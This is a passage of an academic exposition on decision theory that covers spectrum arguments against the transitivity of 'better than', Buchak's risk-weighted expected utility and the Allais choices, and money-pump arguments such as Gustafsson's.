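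A defender of transitivity can say that one of the man's preferences must be mistaken. If each setting, together with the money, has some overall value for him, and the last has less than the first, the value must fall at some step. The man can reply that the two settings at each step feel the same when he compares them. But he can also compare each with a third. Perhaps he can't tell setting 400 from 401, or 350 from 400, but can just tell 350 from 401. Then he has some evidence that 401 is more painful than 400, and the fact that they feel the same when compared directly is no longer a safe reason to move up.

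This reply helps with the self-torturer, but it does not solve the original problem. Each pain in Pummer's series is perceptibly different from the next, so a preference for the shorter pain cannot be explained by a failure to notice that it is more intense.

Quinn advises the man to choose an acceptable stopping point and keep to it, which would leave him rich and in little pain. But when he reaches that point, he will prefer to take one more step, so following Quinn's advice means acting against his preference at the time. Quinn shows how someone with cyclic preferences can act sensibly, but leaves open whether he should have such preferences.

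### Series that mix good and bad

Nebel argues that people who accept all the comparisons in a spectrum argument, whom he calls cyclists, cannot even avoid bad outcomes in favour of good ones. Someone who gives up transitivity might hope to keep this simpler way of judging outcomes, since it seems possible to choose good outcomes over bad ones even if some of the bad ones form a cycle.

Nebel takes the doubling series of pains and adds three years of ecstasy to each life. He supposes that this exactly makes up for the year of agony in the first life, so that the first life is neutral. (A reader who thinks it takes more ecstasy can add more.) The fourth life has eight years of pain that is nearly as intense, and still only three years of ecstasy, so it is bad. Nebel then assumes that anything worse than something bad is also bad, which he calls the badness principle. The fifth life is worse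 than the fourth, so it is bad, and by the same reasoning so is each later life. But cyclists also think that the first life is worse than the last, so the first life must be bad too, which contradicts the assumption that it is neutral.

Nebel's argument never assumes that "worse than" is transitive. It applies the badness principle to one pair at a time.

His most striking series changes the pleasures and the pains together. The first life contains a year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure. At each step, the pleasure becomes slightly more intense and half as long, while the pain becomes slightly milder and twice as long. The last life contains three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain. Each step seems to make the life worse, so if the first life is bad, the last is bad too. But someone who thinks no amount of mild pleasure can make up for agony, and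 that mild pain matters little beside ecstasy, will call the first life bad and the last one good.

Cyclists can deny the badness principle, or deny that anything is good or bad. Nebel considers denying that anything is good or bad absurd, which seems right, but he admits that he has no decisive argument against denying the principle. Temkin has suggested that a similar principle fails for "hairy". In a series of heads, each could have many more hairs than the one before, but spread slightly less evenly. Each head would seem hairier than the one before, but the final head would have a large bald patch and not be hairy. Nebel replies that the number of hairs and their spread should both matter to whether a head is hairy, just as both matter to whether it is hairier than another.

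Nebel also argues from desire. We have reason to want a good outcome and to prefer a better one. Someone who denied that an outcome better than a good one must itself be good might therefore have to want x, prefer y to x, and not want y. Nebel thinks that nobody could have this combination of attitudes.

Cyclists have a better answer than the one about hair. They can say that "bad" just means "worse than a neutral life". The badness principle then means that if x is worse than a neutral life, and y is worse than x, then y is worse than a neutral life. This is transitivity applied to a case where one of the three lives is neutral. Someone who already rejects transitivity can reject the principle for the same reason, and can give a similar account of wanting something rather than nothing. Nebel's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who think goodness and badness are more than the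 results of a comparison. It still shows that cyclists have to give up more than they may have expected, including the belief that anything worse than a bad life must itself be bad.

### Pummer on small differences in intensity

Pummer also argues without assuming transitivity, but he needs no claims about what is good or bad. He starts from the idea behind the step claims, that a slight difference in intensity cannot outweigh every difference in duration. Anyone who denies this accepts what he calls Hypersensitivity.

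We can also compare every pain on the list with two years of torture. Three years of torture are worse than two, so for the highest intensity, some duration is worse than two years of torture. If this is true of one intensity, it would be strange if it were false of the next, which is only slightly milder, because we could make that pain last as long as we liked. But if that step always holds, the claim is true of every intensity on the list, including that of a hangnail. Some number of years with a hangnail would then be worse than two years of torture, which most people deny.

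Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say that at some point in the list a slight drop in intensity determines whether a long pain can be worse than one year at intensity 100. For an opponent of transitivity who uses the five-point rule, this happens between intensities 95 and 94. A long pain at intensity 95 is worse than the year at 100, because the two differ by only five points. At intensity 94 they differ by six, so no pain is worse than that year, even if it lasts a trillion years.

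The same is true of the first formula, which is transitive. Under it, 122 years at intensity 71 are worse than the year at intensity 100, but no length of time at intensity 70 is. Every view that accepts the claim about the two ends has such a boundary, whether or not the view is transitive.

Pummer concludes that the spectrum argument gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity, because its other premises are doubtful when taken together, even if we don't assume transitivity. He considers the objection that his own argument is plausible only because transitivity is. On this objection, if J is worse than A and K is worse than J, we expect K to be worse than A because we expect "worse than" to be transitive. He answers that his principle covers only cases where K is slightly milder than J and much longer, and that it is plausible because it treats like cases alike. If extra duration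 can make up for a slight difference in intensity when we compare K with J, it should also do so when we compare each of them with A.

Someone who holds the Essentially Comparative View can insist that these are different comparisons and that different factors are relevant to each. This reply is consistent, but it does not explain why one point of intensity should matter so much in one comparison and so little in the other.

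Comparing the five-point rule with the formula supports Pummer. People give up transitivity to keep the idea that a slight difference in intensity cannot outweigh a vast difference in duration, but they have to limit that idea anyway.

### Vagueness

Many people suspect that the series of pains is a version of the sorites paradox. In that paradox, a person 2.5 metres tall is tall, and a millimetre can't make the difference between being tall and not being tall, so by small steps a person of 1.5 metres is tall too. The fault in this reasoning has to do with the vagueness of "tall".

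Rachels, Temkin and Derek Parfit all reject the charge that spectrum arguments are like sorites arguments. Parfit pointed out that each step in a sorites argument supposedly makes no difference, while each step in a spectrum argument supposedly makes things better or worse. Kraut agrees with Temkin that the charge fails. He thinks that the First Standard View shouldn't be rejected just because one hair might separate the bald from the not bald.

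Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, answers with an example. One pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. In a series of pleasures, each is slightly less intense but much longer than the one before. Each seems to outdo the one before, because a slight drop in intensity surely cannot stop a pleasure from being ecstatic. But the last pleasure is barely noticeable, so it does not outdo the first. This has the form of a spectrum argument, and each step makes a difference, but its only flaw is that "ecstatic" is vague.

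According to supervaluationism, a leading theory of vagueness, a vague word can be made exact in many acceptable ways, and a claim is true only if it holds on all of them. Suppose there are 50 acceptable places to draw the line between ecstatic and other pleasures, each between a different pair of neighbours. Each step claim then holds on at least 49 of the 50 lines, but exactly one step claim fails on each line. This explains why every step looks right on its own, though the steps cannot all be right.

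Thomas suggests that "better than" may be vague in a similar way. He also shows that every spectrum argument gives rise to a sorites argument much like Pummer's about a hangnail and two years of torture. He does not claim that vagueness is the right answer to every spectrum argument.

His example defeats the general objection that a spectrum argument cannot rest on vagueness, but it is less clear whether vagueness is enough for the series of pains. Wherever we draw the line, there will be a pain that is at least as bad as the next, slightly milder one, however long the milder one lasts. Thomas replies that any theory of vagueness has to make such boundaries acceptable. But little depends on exactly where "tall" stops applying, whereas here the boundary determines whether a trillion extra years of severe pain make things worse. Pummer adds that nobody who understands "bald" could accept that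 a head with exactly one hair is not bald, but some people who understand "worse than" do accept that enough hangnail pain is worse than torture. They consider the argument sound, so they don't need vagueness to explain where it goes wrong.

### Incommensurability

Another reply is that some neighbouring pains are incommensurable, or "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If so, at least one of the argument's claims that one neighbour is better than the other is false, and there is no cycle.

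Nebel doubts that neighbouring pains in the series are hard to compare, because they are very similar, while the usual examples of hard comparisons involve very different things. He also has an argument from his mixed series of lives. He thinks that if two things are comparable and only one is bad, the bad one must be worse. Suppose the first life is bad, and each later life is either worse than the one before or on a par with it. Then the second life must be bad, since otherwise it would be better than the first. By the same reasoning, every later life is bad, including the last, which seemed good.

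Defenders of parity can resist this. They typically hold that if two things are on a par, they remain on a par after a slight change to one. Suppose a life y is on a par with a neutral life, and x is slightly worse than the neutral life. Then x is bad and y is not, but x and y can still be on a par. If so, a series can pass from bad lives to good ones even though no step makes things better.

However, as Thomas points out, parity does not explain why the longer of two neighbouring pleasures, rather than the shorter, should seem better. He proposes combining the two replies, so that some neighbours may be on a par even though it is nearly true, for each pair, that the longer pleasure is better.

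### Whether to trust the intuitions

Some philosophers explain the conflict by arguing that one of the intuitions is unreliable, though they disagree about which. Pummer lists Michael Huemer and Broome among those who distrust intuitions about very large numbers. Huemer argues that we judge how bad something is by how averse to it we feel, and that these feelings do not grow in proportion to quantity. A billion years of mild pain does not feel a thousand times worse to contemplate than a million years, even if it is a thousand times worse. On this account, we should give up the claim about the two ends of the spectrum.

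Alex Voorhoeve doubts the step claims instead. In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of "better than"*, he appeals to a shortcut called similarity-based decision-making. When two options are nearly alike in one respect and very different in another, people tend to ignore the similar one. They therefore compare neighbouring pains by duration alone, but when they compare the first and last pains, the intensities are too different to ignore.

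Voorhoeve's shortcut produces the same pattern as Temkin's two Standard Views. Temkin thinks the pattern reflects what is relevant to each comparison, whereas Voorhoeve thinks it reflects how people save effort. Ignoring one point of intensity is harmless in a single comparison, but over 99 comparisons it means ignoring the whole difference between agony and a hangnail. This makes Voorhoeve's explanation attractive, though it does not show that any particular step claim is false. Similarly, Huemer's explanation shows that we would probably have the intuition about the two ends of the spectrum even if it were mistaken, which weakens the intuition as evidence but does not refute it.

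Huemer has a further argument that does not depend on how intuitions arise. Suppose four pains form a cycle: B is worse than A, C is worse than B, D is worse than C, and A is worse than D. Since B is worse than A and D is worse than C, suffering B and D together seems worse than suffering A and C together. But since C is worse than B and A is worse than D, suffering A and C together seems worse than suffering B and D together. These conclusions cannot both be true. Anyone who accepts such a cycle therefore has to reject another plausible principle, that replacing each part of a collection with something worse makes the whole worse.

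### Choosing from the whole series

Horta objects that giving up transitivity does not help with the problem that spectrum arguments raise. It lets us keep our intuitive verdicts about pairs, but if someone has to choose one pain from the whole series, each option is worse than some other, so those verdicts don't settle which to choose. They could declare one from the middle the best, but it would then have to be better than both of its neighbours, which is as hard for an opponent of transitivity to believe as for a defender. Horta concludes that our intuitions are inconsistent and doubts that they track moral facts.

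In *Reply to Horta* (2014), Temkin argues that the two Standard Views do not contradict each other, because the first applies only to pains of similar intensity and the second only to pains of very different intensity. They conflict only if we add transitivity. He agrees that giving up transitivity would not tell anyone which pain to choose, but says this does not make transitivity true. There may be no best option, just as some philosophers think there are moral dilemmas in which every choice is wrong. Those philosophers believe this because they take the reasons on each side to be real, so Temkin does not think the lack of a best option threatens moral facts.

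Temkin is right that an unwelcome conclusion can be true, but rejecting transitivity would make practical choices considerably harder, as his own example of buying a car illustrates. A buyer choosing among seven models can compare two, discard the worse, compare the better one with the next, and find the best car in six comparisons. This works only if no discarded car is better than the final winner.

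Under the five-point rule, the procedure's result depends on where it starts. Someone who begins with the mildest pain and works upwards will prefer each shorter pain to the one before, and will end with the year of agony. If they begin with the year of agony and work downwards, they will keep it until intensity 94, switch there, switch again at 88, and so on, ending with a pain of intensity 4 that lasts 2⁹⁶ years.

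## Risk-weighted preferences and the case against independence

Rejecting independence is less disruptive than rejecting transitivity. Someone who rejects only independence can still rank every option from best to worst and find the best of seven cars in six comparisons. They disagree with expected utility theory about how the value of a gamble depends on its possible outcomes. This disagreement goes back to a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

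### The Allais choices

Someone will draw one of 100 tickets at random. Four gambles pay out as follows:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The first choice is between A, a 10% chance of $5 million, and B, an 11% chance of $1 million. The second is between C and D. C gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, while D pays $1 million for certain.

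According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people prefer A to B and D to C. With A or B they will probably win nothing, so an extra 1% risk of winning nothing seems worth taking for a prize five times as large. With D they are certain to win a fortune, and the same 1% risk would remove that certainty.

No utility function fits both preferences. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so let u($0) = 0. Then:

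A ≻ B requires 0.10 u($5M) > 0.11 u($1M), so u($5M) > 1.1 u($1M).

D ≻ C requires u($1M) > 0.89 u($1M) + 0.10 u($5M), so u($5M) < 1.1 u($1M).

The table shows how the two preferences violate the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A matches C and B matches D. The principle therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

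### Two coffee drinkers

Expected utility theory explains ordinary caution by the fact that extra money is worth less to people the more they already have. Bernoulli used this explanation to show why a poor man could reasonably refuse a lottery ticket. Buchak thinks it treats two different reasons for caution as one.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes two people who both prefer one cup of coffee for certain to a coin toss between no coffee and two cups. The first loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The second would enjoy another cup just as much as the first one, but would give up a guaranteed cup only for a chance at a very valuable prize. If both maximise expected utility, the second cup must add less utility than the first for both of them. That is true of the first person, but it misdescribes how much the other person likes coffee.

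An economist who uses utility only to summarize preferences won't mind, because they don't take the numbers to measure enjoyment. But the second drinker's attitude can also produce the Allais preferences, which no assignment of utilities can represent as maximizing expected utility.

The economist Matthew Rabin found a further problem in 2000. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If their only reason is that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

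To see why, divide the person's wealth into steps of $110. Because they turn down the bet, the next $110 is worth no more to them than the last $100 they own. Since each dollar is worth no more than the one before, the last $100 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $110. So each step is worth at most 10/11 as much as the step below it. If the next step up is worth 1, then all the steps above their present wealth are together worth at most

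1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11.

The nine steps just below their present wealth come to $990, and are worth at least

1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹ ≈ 14.9.

No prize can therefore make up for losing $1,000.

Armendt points out in *On Risk and Rationality* that the result depends on the words "however rich or poor". He might turn down the small bet today, but thinks he would take it if he had $100,000 more. In a version that covers a limited range of wealth, someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 at every level up to $350,000 must, at $340,000, turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Armendt replies that he would probably accept the small bet at some levels in so wide a range.

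This may be true of Armendt, and it means that Rabin's result does not apply to everyone who turns down a small bet. But a person who would turn it down throughout that range does not seem irrational. Expected utility theory can allow this only if she would also turn down an even chance of winning $635,670 or losing $4,000.

### The risk-weighted formula

Buchak set out her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, in the book *Risk and Rationality*. It belongs to a family of theories in which the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the gamble's other outcomes. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, introduces it with a man choosing between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a job at a start-up:

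| How the start-up does | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0.20 | 1 |
| Moderately well | 0.50 | 4 |
| Very well | 0.29 | 6 |
| Amazingly well | 0.01 | 7 |

The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, so it narrowly beats the stable job. We can get the same figure by starting from the worst result and adding the possible improvements. The man is sure of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2, and a 1% chance of a final 1:

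1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Buchak's rule keeps this sum but passes each probability through a risk function r, which says how much weight a person gives to benefits received only in the best p share of cases. Let x₁ to xₙ be a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, and let qᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Then

REU = u(x₁) + r(q₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(q₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(qₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

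The first term is the utility of the worst outcome, which gets full weight because the person will do at least that well. Each square bracket contains the improvement from one outcome to the next, and the r in front of it is its weight. The risk function r never decreases as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1.

If r(p) = p, the rule is expected utility. If r(p) = p², an 80% chance counts as 0.64 and a 30% chance as 0.09. The start-up is then worth only 3.10, and the man should take the stable job. If r(p) = √p, the start-up is worth 4.88. These three attitudes give the start-up different values even though the utilities and probabilities are the same.

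The cautious person who valued a gamble at the average of its expected and worst payoffs also fits the formula, with r(p) = p/2 for every p below 1 and a jump at certainty. Buchak's book excludes such jumps because it takes r to be continuous, as the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* explains. But a continuous function that rises very steeply near 1 gives almost the same results.

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, starts from another reading of the rule, in which an outcome's weight depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better. In the formula above, that weight is r(the chance of this outcome or better) minus r(the chance of something better). With r(p) = p², the start-up's failure has a probability of 0.2 but a weight of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

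The rule permits both Allais preferences. Let r(p) = p², u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1 and u($5M) = 2:

| Gamble | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| C | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) | 0.9901 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

A ranks above B, and D ranks above C. Choosing A over B lowers the chance of winning anything from 11% to 10%, which reduces the risk-weighted value by 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021. Choosing C over D lowers that chance from 100% to 99%, which reduces the value by 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, more than nine times as much. Both choices also add a 10% chance of the larger prize, which raises the value by 0.01. This gain is larger than the loss in the first choice but smaller than the loss in the second.

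With r(p) = p², these preferences are possible whenever the $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as the $1 million, not only when it is worth exactly twice as much. Under expected utility, the ratio would have to be both above and below 1.1, which is impossible.

The rule also allows caution about small bets without Rabin's consequence. Suppose someone values every dollar equally and gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.47. She turns down the even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, because −100 + 0.47 × 210 = −1.3. But she will risk $1,000 on a coin toss if she could win more than about $1,128.

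### The axioms Buchak keeps

Buchak's rule assigns each gamble a single number, so the preferences of someone who follows it are complete and transitive. They also respect dominance state by state. If one option's outcome is at least as good as another's whichever ticket comes up, that person likes it at least as much. This is the weaker principle that was enough for Savage's businessman when the election alone determined what he would gain or lose.

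Buchak replaces the sure-thing principle with two weaker conditions. The first ensures that a person's preferences among bets reveal which events they consider more probable. The second resembles the sure-thing principle but applies only to options whose payoffs rank the possible states in the same order. It does not cover the Allais gambles, because ticket 1 pays more than ticket 12 under B but less under C.

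She proves in her representation theorem that if someone's preferences satisfy these axioms, they maximise risk-weighted expected utility for exactly one probability function and one risk function. The utility function is also unique apart from its scale and zero point. We can therefore tell the two coffee drinkers apart by their preferences alone. If each is guaranteed one cup and offered a free chance of a second, the drinker who can't tolerate a second cup won't care, but the other will be glad of the chance.

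Buchak describes her axioms as strictly weaker than the usual ones, so everyone who maximises expected utility satisfies them. Defenders of expected utility have to show that rationality requires more than these axioms.

### Risk and the choice of means

Defenders of expected utility often say that it describes how to take means to one's ends, whatever those are. Buchak accepts this aim but thinks it requires more than utilities and probabilities. In a passage that Armendt quotes, she says a person must also decide "what strategy to take towards realizing his ends as a whole".

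The man considering the start-up knows how much he would value each result and how likely it is, but he still has to decide how much a 30% chance of doing better than the stable job should count against a 20% chance of doing worse. Expected utility theory requires him to weigh each chance in proportion to its probability. Buchak thinks this is one reasonable answer among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the decision to a problem of distributive justice among a person's possible future selves, in which the risk function determines how much the better-off selves count. Buchak has also extended her principle to the distribution of goods in a society, which is the subject of *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025).

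Allais instead added a term for the spread of a gamble's results to its expected utility, which in effect makes riskiness something a person can dislike for its own sake. Buchak does not need to assume such a dislike. The second coffee drinker can care only about coffee and still want a guaranteed cup, because the guarantee is part of how she goes about getting coffee. This answers Harsanyi better than saying that the guarantee is one of her ends, since his minister can be cautious about floods without liking or disliking gambling.

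I find this argument convincing for a choice someone makes only once. A person who faces the same gamble thousands of times will get close to the average result, but the man choosing a career gets only one result. Wanting each possible result to be good does not determine how he should trade one against another.

Armendt asks why, if this is so, the theory requires the same risk function at all stakes. One gamble might offer a gain or loss of 10 units of utility, where 10 units is like an unexpected $100. Another might offer a gain or loss of a billion units, where the loss is like a slow death by torture. If the probabilities match, the theory gives them the same weights in both gambles. Armendt compares this to a law that lets drivers depart from the speed limit however they like, provided they do so the same way on every road. Buchak has suggested that separate risk functions would amount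 to separate norms for different kinds of choice, and would make it unclear how to compare gambles of different kinds. Armendt doubts that allowing more caution about torture would create a second norm. Buchak's argument about strategy seems to support him.

The philosopher James Joyce instead explains the Allais preferences as the result of a mistake. On his account, people who are offered a sure million start to think of it as already theirs, and they choose D because people tend to give losses too much weight. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) agrees that this would be irrational and that some people probably do reason this way. She cites a study by Adam Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money. Fourteen of his 38 subjects showed the Allais pattern, and seven of those gave reasons for both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two like Joyce's, and three mixed them.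 Seven people are too few to show which explanation is more common, but Buchak's argument requires only that some people have her reasons and that those reasons are good.

### A million dollars in an uncertain life

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that the Allais preferences are hard to defend on Buchak's own theory once we take into account what could happen after the gamble. For example, someone who wins a million dollars may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit.

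Expected utility theory lets people replace several possible results with a single result worth their average. Suppose a gamble has three equally likely results, with utilities 0, 1 and 2. Its expected utility is 1, and remains 1 if we merge the two worse results into one worth 1/2. In Buchak's theory, with r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 5/9. An even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 1/4, but replacing the two worse results with 1/4 lowers the value of the whole gamble to 4/9. Buchak therefore says that her theory applies only to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the person cares about.

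A million dollars is not a final outcome in this sense, so Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the utility Buchak gave the prize. They set the standard deviation at 0.2, so winning a million moves the centre of the curve by five standard deviations. With r(p) = p², C is now worth about 0.900 and D about 0.887. A is still worth more than B (−0.073 against −0.079). A person following Buchak's rule would therefore choose A over B and C over D, which expected utility theory allows.

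Making the person more cautious does not help. Thoma and Weisberg tried risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ and found that as x rises, B overtakes A before D overtakes C. With a standard deviation of 0.1, values of x from 2.05 to almost 2.9 do produce the Allais pattern. But the person must then think there is less than a 1 in 10²³ chance that life with the million will not be better than the life they would otherwise expect. Thoma and Weisberg add that preferences as common as the Allais preferences should not depend on such narrow assumptions.

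In her first reply, Buchak changes the shape of the curves. She argues that a million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, so the winner's curve should have a high centre and a long tail of worse lives. The curve for life without the money should have a long tail of better lives. She also lowers the value of $5 million from 2 to 1.3. The Allais pattern then returns with r(p) = p² and a spread she gives as 0.17.

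That figure overstates the spread, because it is a scale parameter, which equals the standard deviation only when the curve is symmetrical. With this much skew, the standard deviation is about 0.106, very close to the earlier value that was too small. On her curves, the chance that the winner's life turns out no better than the average life without the money is only about 3 in 10 million, far lower than even a healthy young adult's chance of dying within a year.

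Her second reply is better. She says that the Allais choices are a thought experiment in which people should treat the prizes as final, just as someone considering the trolley problem should not propose jumping in front of the trolley. If people accept these terms, their reasoning is good and her theory captures it, but she concedes that they are misapplying that reasoning if they are thinking about a real million dollars in a real life.

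This preserves the Allais choices as evidence against independence, but the theory then makes a difference to fewer choices in practice. Thoma and Weisberg point out that, by Buchak's own account, her rule and expected utility recommend much the same choices, on plausible assumptions, once we describe the outcomes fully. Rabin's small bet is an example. Someone who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p² will turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 if she considers it alone, because it is worth −$47.50 to her. But suppose her future wealth is already uncertain and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000. Adding the bet barely changes the overall spread, and it is now worth about $4.70 to her, so she should accept. It is therefore hard to use Buchak's theory to justify much of the everyday caution that made it attractive.

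### Gambles without a fixed value

The sure-thing principle lets a person break a complicated choice into parts. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that giving it up leads to bad decisions in sequences of choices and also has a practical drawback. Briggs illustrates the drawback with a frozen yoghurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Someone who maximises expected utility can work out the average utility for the cursed cases and for the rest, then combine the two. On Buchak's theory, this may not work, because the value of one part of a gamble can depend on what happens in the other parts.

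Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that her rule still allows some simplifications. Every cursed yoghurt is worse than every uncursed one, so she can assess the two groups separately. She can't do the same for yoghurts with and without a topping, because each of those groups contains both good and bad results. She admits that this limit makes decisions harder, but thinks it reflects a sensible approach, since anyone buying the yoghurt should mainly think about the curse.

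Joyce makes a related objection about prices, using the example of Jacob, who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. Another offers to buy the same ticket from him for 50 cents. Considered alone, the ticket is worth only 0.3² × $1 = 9 cents to Jacob, so he won't buy it for 10. Selling such a ticket would expose him to a 30% chance of losing $1, and he would need at least 51 cents to accept that risk, so he turns down the second offer too. Yet if he accepted both offers, the tickets would cancel out and he would gain 40 cents for certain.

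Buchak answers that Jacob should not consider the offers separately. If he knows about both, he can see that accepting both is his best plan, and he will buy the first ticket as a step towards it. If he doesn't know that a second offer is coming, he may miss the 40 cents, but he never knowingly turns it down. This is a good reply to Joyce's example. It also means that, under Buchak's theory, people should think about the choices ahead of them, which has consequences for smaller risks.

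### Repeated gambles

People face a great many gambles in a lifetime, and Thoma has argued in later work that this makes Buchak's theory much less distinctive. Suppose Jacob can take an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. One such bet is worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −$25 to him, so he turns it down. With several independent bets, the values of the whole package are as follows:

| Number of bets | Expected gain | Value to Jacob |
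|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 |
| 3 | $150 | about $9 |
| 10 | $500 | about $236 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about $4,155 |

Jacob turns down a single bet but accepts three together, and he values a hundred bets at 83% of their expected gain. As the number of bets grows, wins and losses increasingly offset each other, so his risk function has less effect. If he expects many offers like this and plans for them together, as Buchak advised him to do with the bookmakers, he will accept almost every favourable small bet, as would an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities. If he instead considers each bet alone, he will turn down all hundred, even though he would have accepted them as a package.

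The objection is weaker when risks don't average out. Most people choose a career only a few times, and a serious illness may prevent someone from taking any later gambles. Some losses also happen together, as when a recession leaves someone without a job and lowers the value of their house. Buchak's theory can still differ from expected utility theory in these cases, which are probably the ones where caution matters most.

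### Refusing free information

Someone who maximises expected utility never has a reason to refuse free information before making a choice. At worst, the information leaves her choice unchanged. On Buchak's theory, a person may refuse free information and even pay to avoid it.

In the Allais gambles, for example, a woman with r(p) = p² and the earlier utilities prefers D to C. Before she chooses, a friend offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, C gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 to her, so she will take C. If it is not, C and D both pay $1 million. Accepting the information therefore in effect gives her C, which she considers worse than D, so she asks her friend not to tell her.

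Ahmed, in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, suggests adding $1 to what C pays on tickets 12–100. The woman will then strictly prefer C whatever her friend tells her, but she prefers D until he does. Ahmed finds this "entirely irrational". She knows that she will be glad to have heard his answer, whichever it is, so she must think that at least one of her later judgements would be a mistake.

Buchak replies, in a passage Ahmed quotes from the book, that the information carries a risk. If the winning ticket is number 1, hearing that it is among the first eleven will make $5 million seem very likely, and the woman will choose C and get nothing. From her current point of view, that risk is not worth taking. Buchak accepts that the woman will see things differently once she has the information, but denies that there is any fact about which point of view is better.

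This explains why the woman refuses, but it does not make the refusal look much more reasonable. People sometimes have good reasons to avoid information, for example if they expect it to make them panic. But the woman expects to respond to the information rationally, by the standards of the theory she follows, and she still wants to prevent that response.

Briggs adds a small payment for accepting the information. If it is small enough, the woman will still refuse, although accepting the information and then choosing D would leave her better off whichever ticket wins. Buchak answers that if the woman can't bind herself in advance, this plan is not open to her, because she knows she would choose C once she had the information. Ahmed objects that a plan is open to someone who would carry it out if she wanted to. He compares her with a man who would like exactly one glass of wine, but drinks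 none because he knows the first would make him want a second.

Buchak's other answer is that the woman could decide on D at the start and stick to it after hearing the information. Whether rational people can do this also matters for money pumps. Buchak concedes that her theory is untenable for anyone who holds both that people must treat their own future choices as fixed and that a person can be irrational over time without being irrational at any one moment.

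## Whether money pumps show that violations are irrational

Someone who pays to avoid free information pays to escape a choice she could make at no cost. Defenders of the axioms use money pumps to argue that everyone who violates an axiom is in a similar position, because some possible series of offers would lead them to pay for something they could have had for free.

### The dean's offers

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells it with a job candidate, a dean and three contracts:

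| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the first post is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. He starts with A. The dean charges him $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate prefers each new contract to the old one by more than $20, so he accepts every time. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

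The money pump works only if the candidate treats each offer as the last. Suppose he knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the dean will stop if he refuses one. He can then use backward induction, predicting his later choices and taking them into account now. If he held B, he would pay to return to A. Accepting B would therefore leave him with A and $60 less, and he would rather keep C, having paid only $20. So he accepts the first offer and refuses the second. He has made an ordinary purchase, paying $20 for a contract he prefers to his original one.

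The dean could avoid this problem by keeping the later offers secret, but then the example would prove little because, as Gustafsson says, losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality.

### A pump for people who look ahead

Gustafsson therefore uses a different series, in which accepting any offer ends the dealing:

| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If he refuses |
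|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay the dean $20 to go away | He keeps A and is $20 poorer | Offer 2 |
| 2. Swap A for B | He has B | Offer 3 |
| 3. Swap A for C | He has C | He keeps A |

At the third offer he would take C, which he prefers to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave him with C, so he would accept it and take B, which he prefers to C. Refusing the first offer would then leave him with B, while accepting it would leave him with A and $20 less. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays. He could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, and he knew this from the start.

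Some philosophers object that backward induction assumes too much, because it seems to require the candidate to trust himself to choose rationally even after he has made an irrational choice. Gustafsson designed this series to avoid the problem. Suppose the candidate could reach the third offer without having made an irrational choice. He would then take C, so refusing B at the second offer was irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose he could reach the second offer without having made an irrational choice. He would take B there, so refusing the first offer was irrational, which is again a contradiction. The only rational choice is therefore to pay at the first offer, which ends the series.

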